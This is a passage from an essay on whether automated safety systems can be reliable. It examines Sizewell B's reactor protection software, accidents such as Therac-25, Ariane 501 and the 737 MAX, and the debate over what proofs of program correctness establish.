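Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast, is a good test of the strong claim. Its primary protection system runs identical software on four separate channels, any two of which can together trigger an action. A secondary system of fixed circuits, with no software, backs it up. When an MP asked in 1989 about relying solely on computers, Michael Spicer, the minister responsible, said that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). Protection against the rarer faults would therefore depend on the computers alone.

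For the first 30 minutes after the system detects a dangerous condition, operators can't override its shutdown of the reactor. They can take only steps known to be helpful, such as switching in another cooling system. Thompson wanted people to check the computer's decisions. The designers did almost the opposite because automatic control hides the first signs of a fault, and operators who haven't been running the plant by hand need time to find out what has happened.

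The software caused a long argument. It interested many scientists and engineers outside the nuclear industry, and the MP Paul Flynn asked for a statement on it in the House of Commons. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records the government's reply that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The inspectorate had also published its requirements.

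It was difficult to decide how reliable such software could be shown to be. In 1991 the inspectorate judged that it might accept a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, but only if the software fully met a stringent set of requirements. A demand is an occasion on which the reactor needs protecting. The inspectorate did not think anyone could demonstrate one failure in 100,000 demands with the techniques available.

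The programmers had worked in a fairly traditional way. They wrote most of the code in PL/M 86, an Intel language, working from a specification and under standards meant to exclude error-prone practices. Much of the more mathematical checking was done after the code was written, hence the word "Retrospective" in the title of Ward (1993), *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*. Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. The buyer's own assessment took about as much effort as the supplier had put into developing the system. It used different techniques, so it produced new evidence instead of only reviewing the supplier's. The Advisory Committee later called the whole exercise very expensive for the "rather modest" reliability that resulted.

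That reliability was one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times worse than the 1991 limit. The safety case required more of the secondary system's simple fixed circuits than of the computers, at one failure in 10,000 demands. The advantage of the computers' lower requirement was that people could test it. About 4,600 simulated demands without a failure would support it with 99 per cent confidence. At five minutes a test, the average at Sizewell B, this comes to about 16 days of continuous running.

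A system that fails once in 1,000 demands can be fit to protect a reactor because it doesn't have to do so alone. If a fault that only the computers guard against happens once in 10,000 years, and the computers miss one such fault in 1,000, the reactor goes unprotected about once in 10 million years. More frequent faults would put more demands on the computers, but the secondary system is a backup for those.

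These figures are partly judgements. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, found that the reliability they could claim for the primary and secondary systems was limited by the rates they assigned to common-mode failures, rather than by random breakdowns. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several channels at once. A fault in software that all four channels share is an obvious candidate for such a cause. More recent research published by ONR, the present British nuclear regulator, still found a lack of guidance on estimating software failures for models of a plant's overall risk.

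A licence shows that inspectors were satisfied, not that a system has worked well in operation. The best operating record in the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' survey came from the Canadian CANDU reactors, which had used computers to decide when to trip since the early 1980s. By 1991 these computers had run for 288 computer-years. All their failures had been in the safe direction, making an unnecessary trip more likely but not preventing a necessary one, and they hadn't caused any unnecessary trips. In the conventional parts of the system, about one failure in four was potentially dangerous. The committee attributed the computers' record largely to the system's continual self-checking, which turned dangerous failures into safe ones, as is possible when a system has a safe default.

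This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because a protection system spends nearly all its time monitoring a healthy reactor, and 288 computer-years may include very few real emergencies. The committee itself warned that operating experience was far from enough to show that any of these systems was free of design faults.

Even so, "not ever" was too strong for reactors. Engineers built an automatic protection system for Sizewell B that inspectors accepted as reliable enough for its role, and comparable systems had worked well elsewhere. Thompson wrote that no reliable automatic safety control system for a reactor was possible. He made no exception for simple systems, so his claim covers Sizewell B's software, which mostly compares measurements and calculated quantities with limits, even if it is not the kind of expert system he was criticising.

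The reply also points out that oddly little of his argument depends on computers. A fixed circuit, like a program, carries out a specification that somebody wrote in advance, and that specification may also leave something out. Reactors had automatic protection of this kind long before they had software. If Thompson's argument worked against Sizewell B's computers, it would work against the secondary system too.

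He was right, however, about the source of the remaining danger. The figure of one failure in 1,000 depends on the engineers having listed the possible demands correctly and knowing roughly how often each occurs. Simulated tests draw on the same list, so they can't reveal what is missing from it. The Advisory Committee found that mistakes in setting out a system's requirements generally have the most serious effects, and it did not believe claims of perfection even for programs of relatively modest complexity.

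### What remains of the strong claim

A narrower version of the strong claim is defensible. No computer that acts on rules written in advance can do a task reliably enough on its own if the setting keeps producing situations that its rules handle badly, no default action is safe, and the task allows almost no mistakes. Better hardware and more careful programming would not change this, because the difficulty comes from the setting and the task. The claim does not apply to a reactor trip, which has a safe default, or to a billing program, whose mistakes people can tolerate.

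The strong claim applies to launch on warning, because an enemy has every reason to create situations that the designers didn't foresee, and neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default. The system would also have many chances to make a mistake and could tolerate very few. Phillips counted 148 conferences over possible attacks, or about 100 a year. If a computer had judged those cases and been wrong once in 1,000, as the Sizewell B safety case allowed, it would have launched missiles by mistake about once every ten years. At one error in 10,000, the lowest rate the inspectorate would consider in 1991, it would have been about once a century. The calculation is crude, because many of the 148 cases were probably easy to dismiss, but even once a century is far too often to start a nuclear war by accident.

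Thompson's practical advice was to keep automated decision-making out of any complex task in which people can't effectively supervise it. That is good advice for launch on warning, but following it at Sizewell B would leave the first half hour of an emergency to operators who don't yet know what has gone wrong.

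## Where failures come from: the evidence of accidents

Thompson assumed that computers in serious accidents have usually followed their instructions, and that either the specification was wrong or the computer was used in a setting the specification was not written for. If he was right, more careful programming would prevent few accidents. The same can happen with much simpler devices. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations quoted an estimate that a household fuse fails once in one to ten million years, but that about once in a thousand years it is the wrong fuse, or someone has replaced it with copper wire. Making the fuses themselves ten times more reliable would hardly make the house safer.

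One can test Thompson's assumption against accident reports. For each accident, one can compare what the software was supposed to do with what it did, then ask whether software that perfectly matched its specification would have prevented the accident.

### Therac-25: the code was wrong

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. There was no official investigation, so the standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together from public documents.

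The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the beam current was about 100 times higher in X-ray mode because the beam had to pass through a metal target that turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The software was supposed to keep the beam off unless the equipment matched the chosen mode.

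In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed corrections finished within that time. The patient received a beam of X-ray strength with no target in the way. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient at the same hospital.

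A second fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. To keep it from being zero, the program added one to it on every pass through a set-up routine. But the variable could hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check.

These were faults in the code, so Thompson's assumption is wrong about this case. Operators correct typing mistakes every day, so nobody needed to imagine an unusual situation, and a correct program would have prevented these three overdoses. The causes of the others are less certain.

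The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations nevertheless treated it as a specification problem. It thought the accidents could probably have been avoided if the programmers had received a complete description of how the machine could fail and how operators might misuse it. This may be true, but one could say of almost any coding fault that the specification should have warned against it. If all such faults count as specification errors, the claim that specifications cause most accidents becomes true by definition.

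The rest of the machine's design made the faults much more dangerous. Leveson reports that the fault behind the Tyler accidents was also in the software of an earlier model, the Therac-20, but that machine had separate hardware interlocks that blocked the beam if the equipment was in the wrong position. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

It had poor grounds for doing so. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out software faults. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and claimed to have made them at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima machine had been modified by September, but in December it gave a patient the first of two overdoses there. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until investigators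 understood the later accidents. The Therac-25 is therefore bad evidence for Thompson's strong claim but very good evidence for the weak one.

### Warsaw: the computer did not recognize a landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. The crew had tried to brake as soon as the first wheels touched the ground, but nothing happened.

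An airliner slows down after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Reversers and spoilers can cause a crash if they operate in flight, so Airbus designed the A320 to keep them locked until it had landed. The computer used sensors to detect the landing, and unlocked the reversers and spoilers when the shock absorbers in the landing gear were compressed on both sides. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*, the wheel brakes began to work only when the wheels were turning at a rate equivalent to 72 knots.

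The control tower had warned the crew about windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they approached faster than usual, as their manual instructed. According to the official report, as reproduced by the University of Bielefeld, the aircraft was flying about 20 knots faster than recommended for its weight at a height of 50 feet. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers did not start to work until then. The wheel brakes took even longer, because the tyres were sliding on water instead of turning.

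The computer had followed its rules, and any program that met its specification would have done the same. The designers had assumed that on the ground an aircraft's weight would compress the landing gear on both sides and its wheels would turn, but for those nine seconds neither was true. A rule that accepted compression on one side would have started the braking sooner but given less protection against spoilers and reversers operating in the air.

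It is harder to say how much the rule contributed to the accident. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that discussions of computers in air crashes often lacked the numbers needed to judge whether an effect was important. Here the aircraft covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns, more than a quarter of a 2,800-metre runway. But the computer's rule was one of several causes. *Accident Details* notes that the crew were also landing too fast, and that nobody had told them that the wind had changed direction or that the runway drained badly.

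### Ariane 501: a rule inherited from another rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up less than 40 seconds later. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the software of two identical units, one active and one backup, that measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, a successful earlier rocket.

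Part of this software aligned the instruments before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight. On Ariane 4, keeping it running had allowed engineers to resume a countdown that stopped in the last few seconds, without spending 45 minutes or more realigning the instruments. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers presumably thought it unwise to change software that worked.

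The alignment program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The software detected the error and, as its specification required, reported a failure, stored a record of it and shut down the processor.

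The backup unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a change of direction that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore it apart.

The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, and because they thought that these values either had a physical limit or would stay well within the permitted range. This was true on Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody checked the engineers' reasoning against that trajectory.

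The Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors" in the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the real cause was faulty engineering rather than software. He said the engineers had failed to establish what the new rocket and its environment required, and had designed the on-board computing system badly. The Board had reason to call the unprotected conversion a design error, since protecting it would have saved the flight. However, the specification did not mention the new trajectory. On either account, the case mostly supports Thompson's assumption.

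It does not support his conclusion that nobody can find such gaps in advance. The engineers knew Ariane 5's trajectory before the launch. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the failure, and simulations after the accident reproduced it exactly. The project team had originally planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but decided against it in 1992, partly because the units were supposed to have passed their own tests already and partly because the test equipment could not match their precision. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations heard that someone had vetoed a relevant test programme because of its cost.

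The decision to shut down the processor came from a habit of preparing only for random hardware failures. Turning off a broken unit and using the other makes sense, but it doesn't help when both contain the same mistake. Thomas (2017), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, says that safety engineers traditionally left design mistakes out of their calculations because they assumed good practice would eliminate them. The Inquiry Board recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

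### The 737 MAX: one sensor and a quick pilot

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger than those on earlier 737s and further forward on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed up at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor measured too steep an angle while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

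On 29 October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down in response. The pilots corrected it, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines flight took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS again responded to the false readings, and 157 people died.

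MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not included the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

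A program that followed the original specification perfectly would still have crashed both aircraft. Boeing changed the specification to prevent another crash. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

The software also failed to meet one of Boeing's requirements. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. It might have helped the Lion Air crew to suspect the sensor, but it would not have revealed MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

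As with Ariane, the dangerous situation was not very unusual. Sensors fail regularly, and engineers have known for decades that a system that relies on one sensor will sometimes get a false reading. Thompson's assumption holds for Warsaw and the 737 MAX, and with some qualification for Ariane, but the designers could have anticipated the situation in all three cases.

### Counting the causes

Four famous accidents can't establish what usually goes wrong. Several researchers have therefore counted larger numbers of failures, although they counted different things.

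The sociologist Donald MacKenzie collected reports of computer-related accidental deaths up to the end of 1992. In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994) he estimated a worldwide total of 1,100, give or take 1,000. He attributed about 4 per cent of the deaths to physical causes such as broken components, about 3 per cent to software errors and more than 90 per cent to the interaction between people and computers. The last category includes aircraft crews who misread or mistyped information and factory workers who came within reach of a robot.

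These figures suggest that faulty code caused few of the known deaths. They don't show that specifications caused the rest, because the human interaction category includes operators' mistakes as well as bad designs. A single disaster can also change the percentages greatly. Most of the deaths from software errors came from one event in February 1991, when an American Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile and 28 soldiers died. A rounding error in the battery's clock had grown during about 100 hours of continuous use. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. The designers had expected the battery to run for only a few hours at a time, so even this failure depended partly on how the battery was used.

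Robyn Lutz avoided the problem of large disasters by studying errors that had not yet hurt anyone. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), she examined 387 software errors found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. This supports Thompson's assumption well, but engineers found these errors late in testing, when the software parts were being put together, and earlier tests had already removed many simple coding errors.

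*Out of Control*, first published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1995, classified 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the stage of the system's life at which the main cause arose. Fifteen came from the specification, and seven from changes made after the system was in use. Design and implementation accounted for five, operation and maintenance for another five, and installation for the remaining two.

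The specification is the largest category, but it accounts for less than half of the incidents, and the sample is only 34. Seven of the incidents followed changes, which can cause failures even when they are small. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations describes a change to the software of American telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing. It contained a fault that cut off long-distance calls along the eastern seaboard for several hours.

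Anyone who counts accidents by cause has to choose a main cause for each one. Thomas imagines a motorist who skids on oil while driving too fast round a corner and hits a road sign. The speed, the oil and the position of the sign all contributed, and each had its own causes. In the same way, one investigator could blame the Warsaw accident on the specification, while another blamed the crew or the weather. The percentages therefore partly reflect how investigators classify accidents.

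Still, in all the studies, coding errors are a minority of the serious problems that remain after ordinary testing. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise rejected the popular view that software fails mainly because of bugs in the code. It also warned against automatically blaming operators, because a bad design may have led them into the mistake.

Design mistakes are not unique to computers either. A study cited by the Advisory Committee found that they caused 23 per cent of accidents with industrial pipes and vessels.

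### Driverless cars and situations nobody programmed

Driverless cars learn much of their behaviour from data, so their designers don't write a rule for every situation. Two problems at the American company Waymo show that both difficulties found in older systems remain.

In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo updated its software in November, and in December it filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles. The district reported further cases after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

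Encounters with school buses were foreseeable. The law was clear and Waymo wanted its cars to obey it, so the requirement was adequate, but the cars did not meet it. The failure is therefore closer to Therac-25 than to Warsaw, where the requirement itself was inadequate, but it is harder to repair than Therac-25. A programmer can correct the line of code that lets a variable return to zero. Learned behaviour may have no such line, and the fault may survive an update meant to remove it.

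The other problem occurred on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo says it had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the cars waited for answers.

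Waymo had planned for a broken traffic light, but not adequately for a very large number of them at once. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and that it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. As with the alignment program on Ariane 5, a sensible rule had stayed in use after the conditions that justified it had changed.

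### What accident files leave out

Accident reports are a good source of information about how systems fail, but they contain little about how often. A report on Warsaw, for example, describes one landing without counting the landings in which the same rule worked or prevented reversers from opening in the air.

The files also overrepresent failures that injure people. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) points out that most computer failures injure nobody, and that failures become public only when they are of general interest. Neumann's list of computer problems, *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, likewise consists mainly of publicly reported cases and contains few successes. Better records might not exist. When Daniel Jackson, who chaired the National Research Council's study, presented its work in *dependable software* (2005), he gave the annual number of American deaths from software as a question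 mark.

Even an accurate figure for the share of failures caused by bad specifications can mislead. Suppose a group of systems has ten failures a year from bad specifications and ten from bad code. If better programming prevented nine of the coding failures, specifications would cause ten of the remaining 11. Their share would rise from 50 to 91 per cent, although the specifications were no worse and the systems were much safer. A large share of specification failures may therefore partly reflect programmers' success in removing other mistakes.

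Estimating how often a system fails requires a record of its successful use as well as its failures. The American telephone network had such a record, because from 1992 companies had to report every breakdown that affected more than 30,000 customers. Kuhn studied two years of these reports and found that the network was available more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Software errors caused only 2 per cent of the lost service, measured by customers affected and the length of each breakdown, while overloads caused 44 per cent and human error 28 per cent.

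Software's share of the failures also depends on the measure. Excluding overloads, natural events and other causes that may be specific to telephones, software accounts for 24 per cent of the remaining breakdowns but only 9 per cent of the lost service. Software failures were fairly common but tended to be short or to affect fewer people. Kuhn thought this was partly because the network's software was good at detecting errors and could send calls around a broken switch. An accident file would have included the few large breakdowns but not the calls that got through.

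## What a proof of correctness establishes

A programmer can test only a small share of the inputs a program may receive, which is one reason faults like those in the Therac-25 survive. Formal verification covers every input at once, with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. McCarthy (1989) says in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each wrote such a proof for a small program in the early days of computing. In a draft, *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education* (1978), he called it "a continuing disgrace" that people still debugged programs, and he thought they should instead prove them correct and have a computer check the proof. If proofs can do what he hoped, they might supply the adequate grounds that Borning and Parnas found missing.

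### A proof for a very small program

Suppose a program multiplies two whole numbers, n and m, by repeated addition. It keeps a running total and a count, which both start at zero. While the count is below n, the program adds m to the total and 1 to the count. Then it outputs the total. For 3 × 4, the total goes from 0 to 4, 8 and 12.

Suppose a program multiplies n by m by repeatedly adding m to a total and 1 to a count, stopping when the count reaches n. A tester could try a million pairs of numbers and still leave most untried. The proof relies on the total always equalling the count times m after each addition. This is true at the start, when both are zero. Each addition keeps it true, because the total grows by m and the count by 1. The count keeps rising, so it eventually reaches n and the program stops. The total is then n × m, whatever the two numbers are. Robert Floyd published a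 general form of this method in 1967.

The proof assumes that the count can reach n. The variable in the Therac-25 went back to zero after 255, and if the count did the same, the program would never finish computing 300 × 2. The mathematics would still be sound, but it would describe a machine that can hold numbers of any size.

A better proof would include the machine's limit, and the specification would then have to define what happens when a number is too big. Abramson and Pike (2011) use a similar example in *When Formal Systems Kill*. They suggest that formal methods may be most valuable at this stage, because designers have to settle such questions before anyone writes the software. They also point out that every verification depends on assumptions, including unwritten ones, such as that nobody will smash the computer.

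### Smith's factoring program

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) for a symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war. He asked whether a proof of correctness could have prevented the false alarm at Thule, and thought it could not have.

Smith began with how people build computer systems. They first form a model of the part of the world the system will deal with. The model for a machine that gives patients drugs might include their weight but not their taste in music. The specification then describes, in terms of the model, what the system must achieve, and the program describes how. For a milk delivery round, the specification might be to visit every shop once by the shortest route, and the program would list each turn. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will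 satisfy the specification.

In Smith's example, a program is specified to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. It tries pairs of numbers until it finds one that works, and the programmer proves that it meets the specification. The programmer then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14, because the program always answers 1 and C. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1 in the specification. After the programmer corrects this, the program may still answer −1 and −14.

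Smith stopped there, but the specification, which at first seemed complete in one line, needs a third correction. If it requires whole numbers greater than 1, no program can meet it for 7, which has no such factors, so it must also define what the program should do with prime numbers.

Smith concluded that a proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions, the program and its specification, are compatible. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". When the two disagree, the error may be in the specification, because specifications for real systems are complicated and have bugs too. In practice, people usually adjust both until they match.

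Comparing a program with its specification still exposes many mistakes, because a careless slip in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Smith accepted that even trying to write a proof exposes mistakes. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had pointed out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that the comparison has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. When a program fails during development, programmers change it to fit the specification, or change the specification to fit the program, so both may end up containing the same misunderstanding.

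### What the model leaves out

Smith was more worried about the model itself. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but he said nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world. If the designers of the Thule radar had proved its program correct, they would still have had no reason to discover the problem with the moon, because their model didn't include the moon. He also gave the smaller example of traffic lights that miss bicycles because they detect cars by the metal in them. He had seen another set of lights change when a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction.

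More careful designers would leave out less, but Smith doubted they could include everything. He imagined ordering a refrigerator from a supplier who would build exactly what the contract specified. The buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees and a limit on electricity use, then receive a cold plastic bag. The contract would also need to rule out a refrigerator that weighs a ton or fires projectiles when the door opens. And even a good refrigerator will violate the temperature requirement if someone runs a toaster inside it. People use common sense to fill these gaps, but Smith observed that the programs of his time had none.

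Smith ended by predicting another moonrise, in almost the same words as the title of Thompson's article, but his conclusion was more modest than Thompson's. He argued that no proof can guarantee that a system will do what people intend. This belongs with the weak claim because it leaves open whether the system will do so reliably. He applied the argument to people as well, because they also reason with partial models. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons down.

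### When specification and intention cannot differ

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that Smith's argument doesn't cover every system. Consider a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, which for 12 and 18 is 6. Its users want exactly what the mathematical definition says. The specification can state that definition, and there is no relevant fact about the outside world, such as the presence of the moon, for it to omit. By the time Ladkin wrote, Robert Boyer and Yuan Yu had proved programs correct down to the instructions for a commercial microprocessor.

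The microprocessor may still break, so Ladkin suggested proving a weaker statement, that either the hardware has failed or the answer is right. This is useful in practice because an owner who gets a wrong answer knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. He treated human operators in a similar way. A designer can prove that the system will be safe if its operators follow their instructions, but this doesn't establish that they will. At Boeing, the corresponding assumption would have been the false one that pilots would correct MCAS within seconds.

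Ladkin also denied that all specifications depend on models in Smith's sense. A scale model of an aircraft is a separate object that resembles the real one in some ways but not others, whereas someone who counts five oranges in a bowl is describing the bowl itself. If people could know the world only through models, he argued, they could never check whether a model resembled it. So they must have some direct knowledge of the world, which they could sometimes put straight into a specification. A description can also leave things out and still be true, as "My jacket is red" is true even if it doesn't mention the pockets.

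Ladkin is right about the jacket, but his point doesn't apply to the radar at Thule. A radar specification can describe missiles correctly and still fail because it leaves out the moon. Ladkin conceded this when he called requirements the "logical weak point" and listed the missile-warning system among the cases where nobody can establish precisely that specification and intention match. Smith had already called the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. So Ladkin refuted the claim that proof can never show that a system does what people intend, but his exceptions don't include the systems that worried Smith most.

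The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made a similar distinction in *A position paper on Software Reliability*. He described the specification as a "logical firewall" between the person who writes a program and the person who uses it. Mathematics can settle, at least in principle, whether the program meets the specification. The question of whether such a program will suit its surroundings is of a different kind, because people seldom have a formal description of those surroundings. Dijkstra avoided the phrase "software reliability" because he thought it confused the two questions.

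Dijkstra's division fits the accidents well. The faults at Tyler and Yakima were on the programmer's side of the firewall, and the rule that failed to recognise the landing at Warsaw was on the other. Dijkstra refused to call either side more important, but he thought scientists were justified in regarding work on the second as a waste of their time. That may be a reasonable way for a mathematician to choose research topics, but someone deciding whether to switch on a radiation machine needs to know both whether the program meets its specification and whether the specification is the right one.

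### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that a formal proof would give anyone much confidence in a program, even when the specification is right.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argues that mathematicians become confident in a theorem because other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, find simpler versions and use the result elsewhere, and that formal logic plays little part. The paper gives examples of errors that were hard to find. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took 11 years for Percy Heawood to find a fatal flaw in it. Later, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results in topology, and neither could find the other's mistake.

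De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do any of this for a program. They imagined that a 300-line program might have a 20,000-line proof with no interesting ideas in it, which nobody would be eager to show a friend. Real specifications are also long and peculiar (the French national railway had more than 3,000 rates of pay) and they keep changing, so even someone who finished a proof would soon have to start again. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never report that a real program was correct.

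De Millo and colleagues also feared that the more certain designers are that a system cannot fail, the fewer precautions they take, and the worse the failure is when it comes. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be proved correct. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the *Titanic*. The Ariane 501 engineers were similarly overconfident about the variables they left unprotected.

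Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, wrote a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) about the paper. He later commented that the paper had made some excellent observations but had presented the choice as either ignoring verification altogether or believing its most naive supporters, of whom he admitted there were quite a few. Other readers also wrote in, and one of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* distinguished errors in programming from errors in the specification, as Dijkstra did.

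The argument about readers is weaker now than it was in 1979. If a computer can check each step of a long proof, people don't have to read it. They must still trust the checking program, but it can be fairly small and can check thousands of proofs, so many people can study and use it, much as mathematicians do with a theorem. They can also read the specification, which is where a proof helps least. The warning about the *Titanic* still holds, because it concerns what engineers do after they have a proof.

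### Proofs and physical machines

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished between an algorithm, which is a logical structure, and a program, which makes a physical machine do things. Logic can prove facts about the algorithm, but only experience can show what a machine will do. He therefore concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

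Fetzer's targets included the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, whom William Rapaport quotes at the start of a bibliography, *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012). Hoare had written that pure deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it. But he had already allowed for Fetzer's objection by writing that confidence in a fully proved system would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

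Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, replied in March 1989 with a letter that the journal printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a position nobody held, since researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs. They also said he was wrong to claim that programs in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, don't lend themselves to verification. Fetzer called them the "Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots, but he conceded that his sentence about assembly language might be literally false. The editor, Peter Denning, replied that the article had gone through four rounds of revision.

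The two sides disagreed less than their insults suggest. The ten did not claim that a proof could guarantee what a physical machine would do, and Fetzer later pointed out in an online argument that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. His main point is true, but it applies equally to bridges. An engineer's calculation can't rule out a bad batch of steel, so engineers also test the steel, but nobody thinks they should stop calculating.

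A similar dispute led to a lawsuit in Britain. A Ministry of Defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, had designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised a mathematical proof of its design. Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, had proved that the specification agreed with a more detailed description of how the chip worked. She had only partly completed the proof for the next level of detail, and the laboratory had checked the circuits themselves mainly by simulation. Charter Technologies, which had a licence to exploit VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 for misrepresenting what had been proved. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge had to decide what counts as a proof. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described the case in *Computers, Formal Proofs, and the Law Courts* (1992).

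Cohn had been careful to say that logic cannot apply to a physical chip or to its designers' intention. Both sides of the Fetzer dispute cited her. The ten recommended one of her reports on VIPER as an example of good work in verification, and Fetzer praised a forthcoming paper of hers for its grasp of the issues, although he was surprised that she had also signed a letter against him. The trouble with VIPER was that customers heard "proved correct" but not which descriptions the proof had compared.

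### What verified systems have achieved

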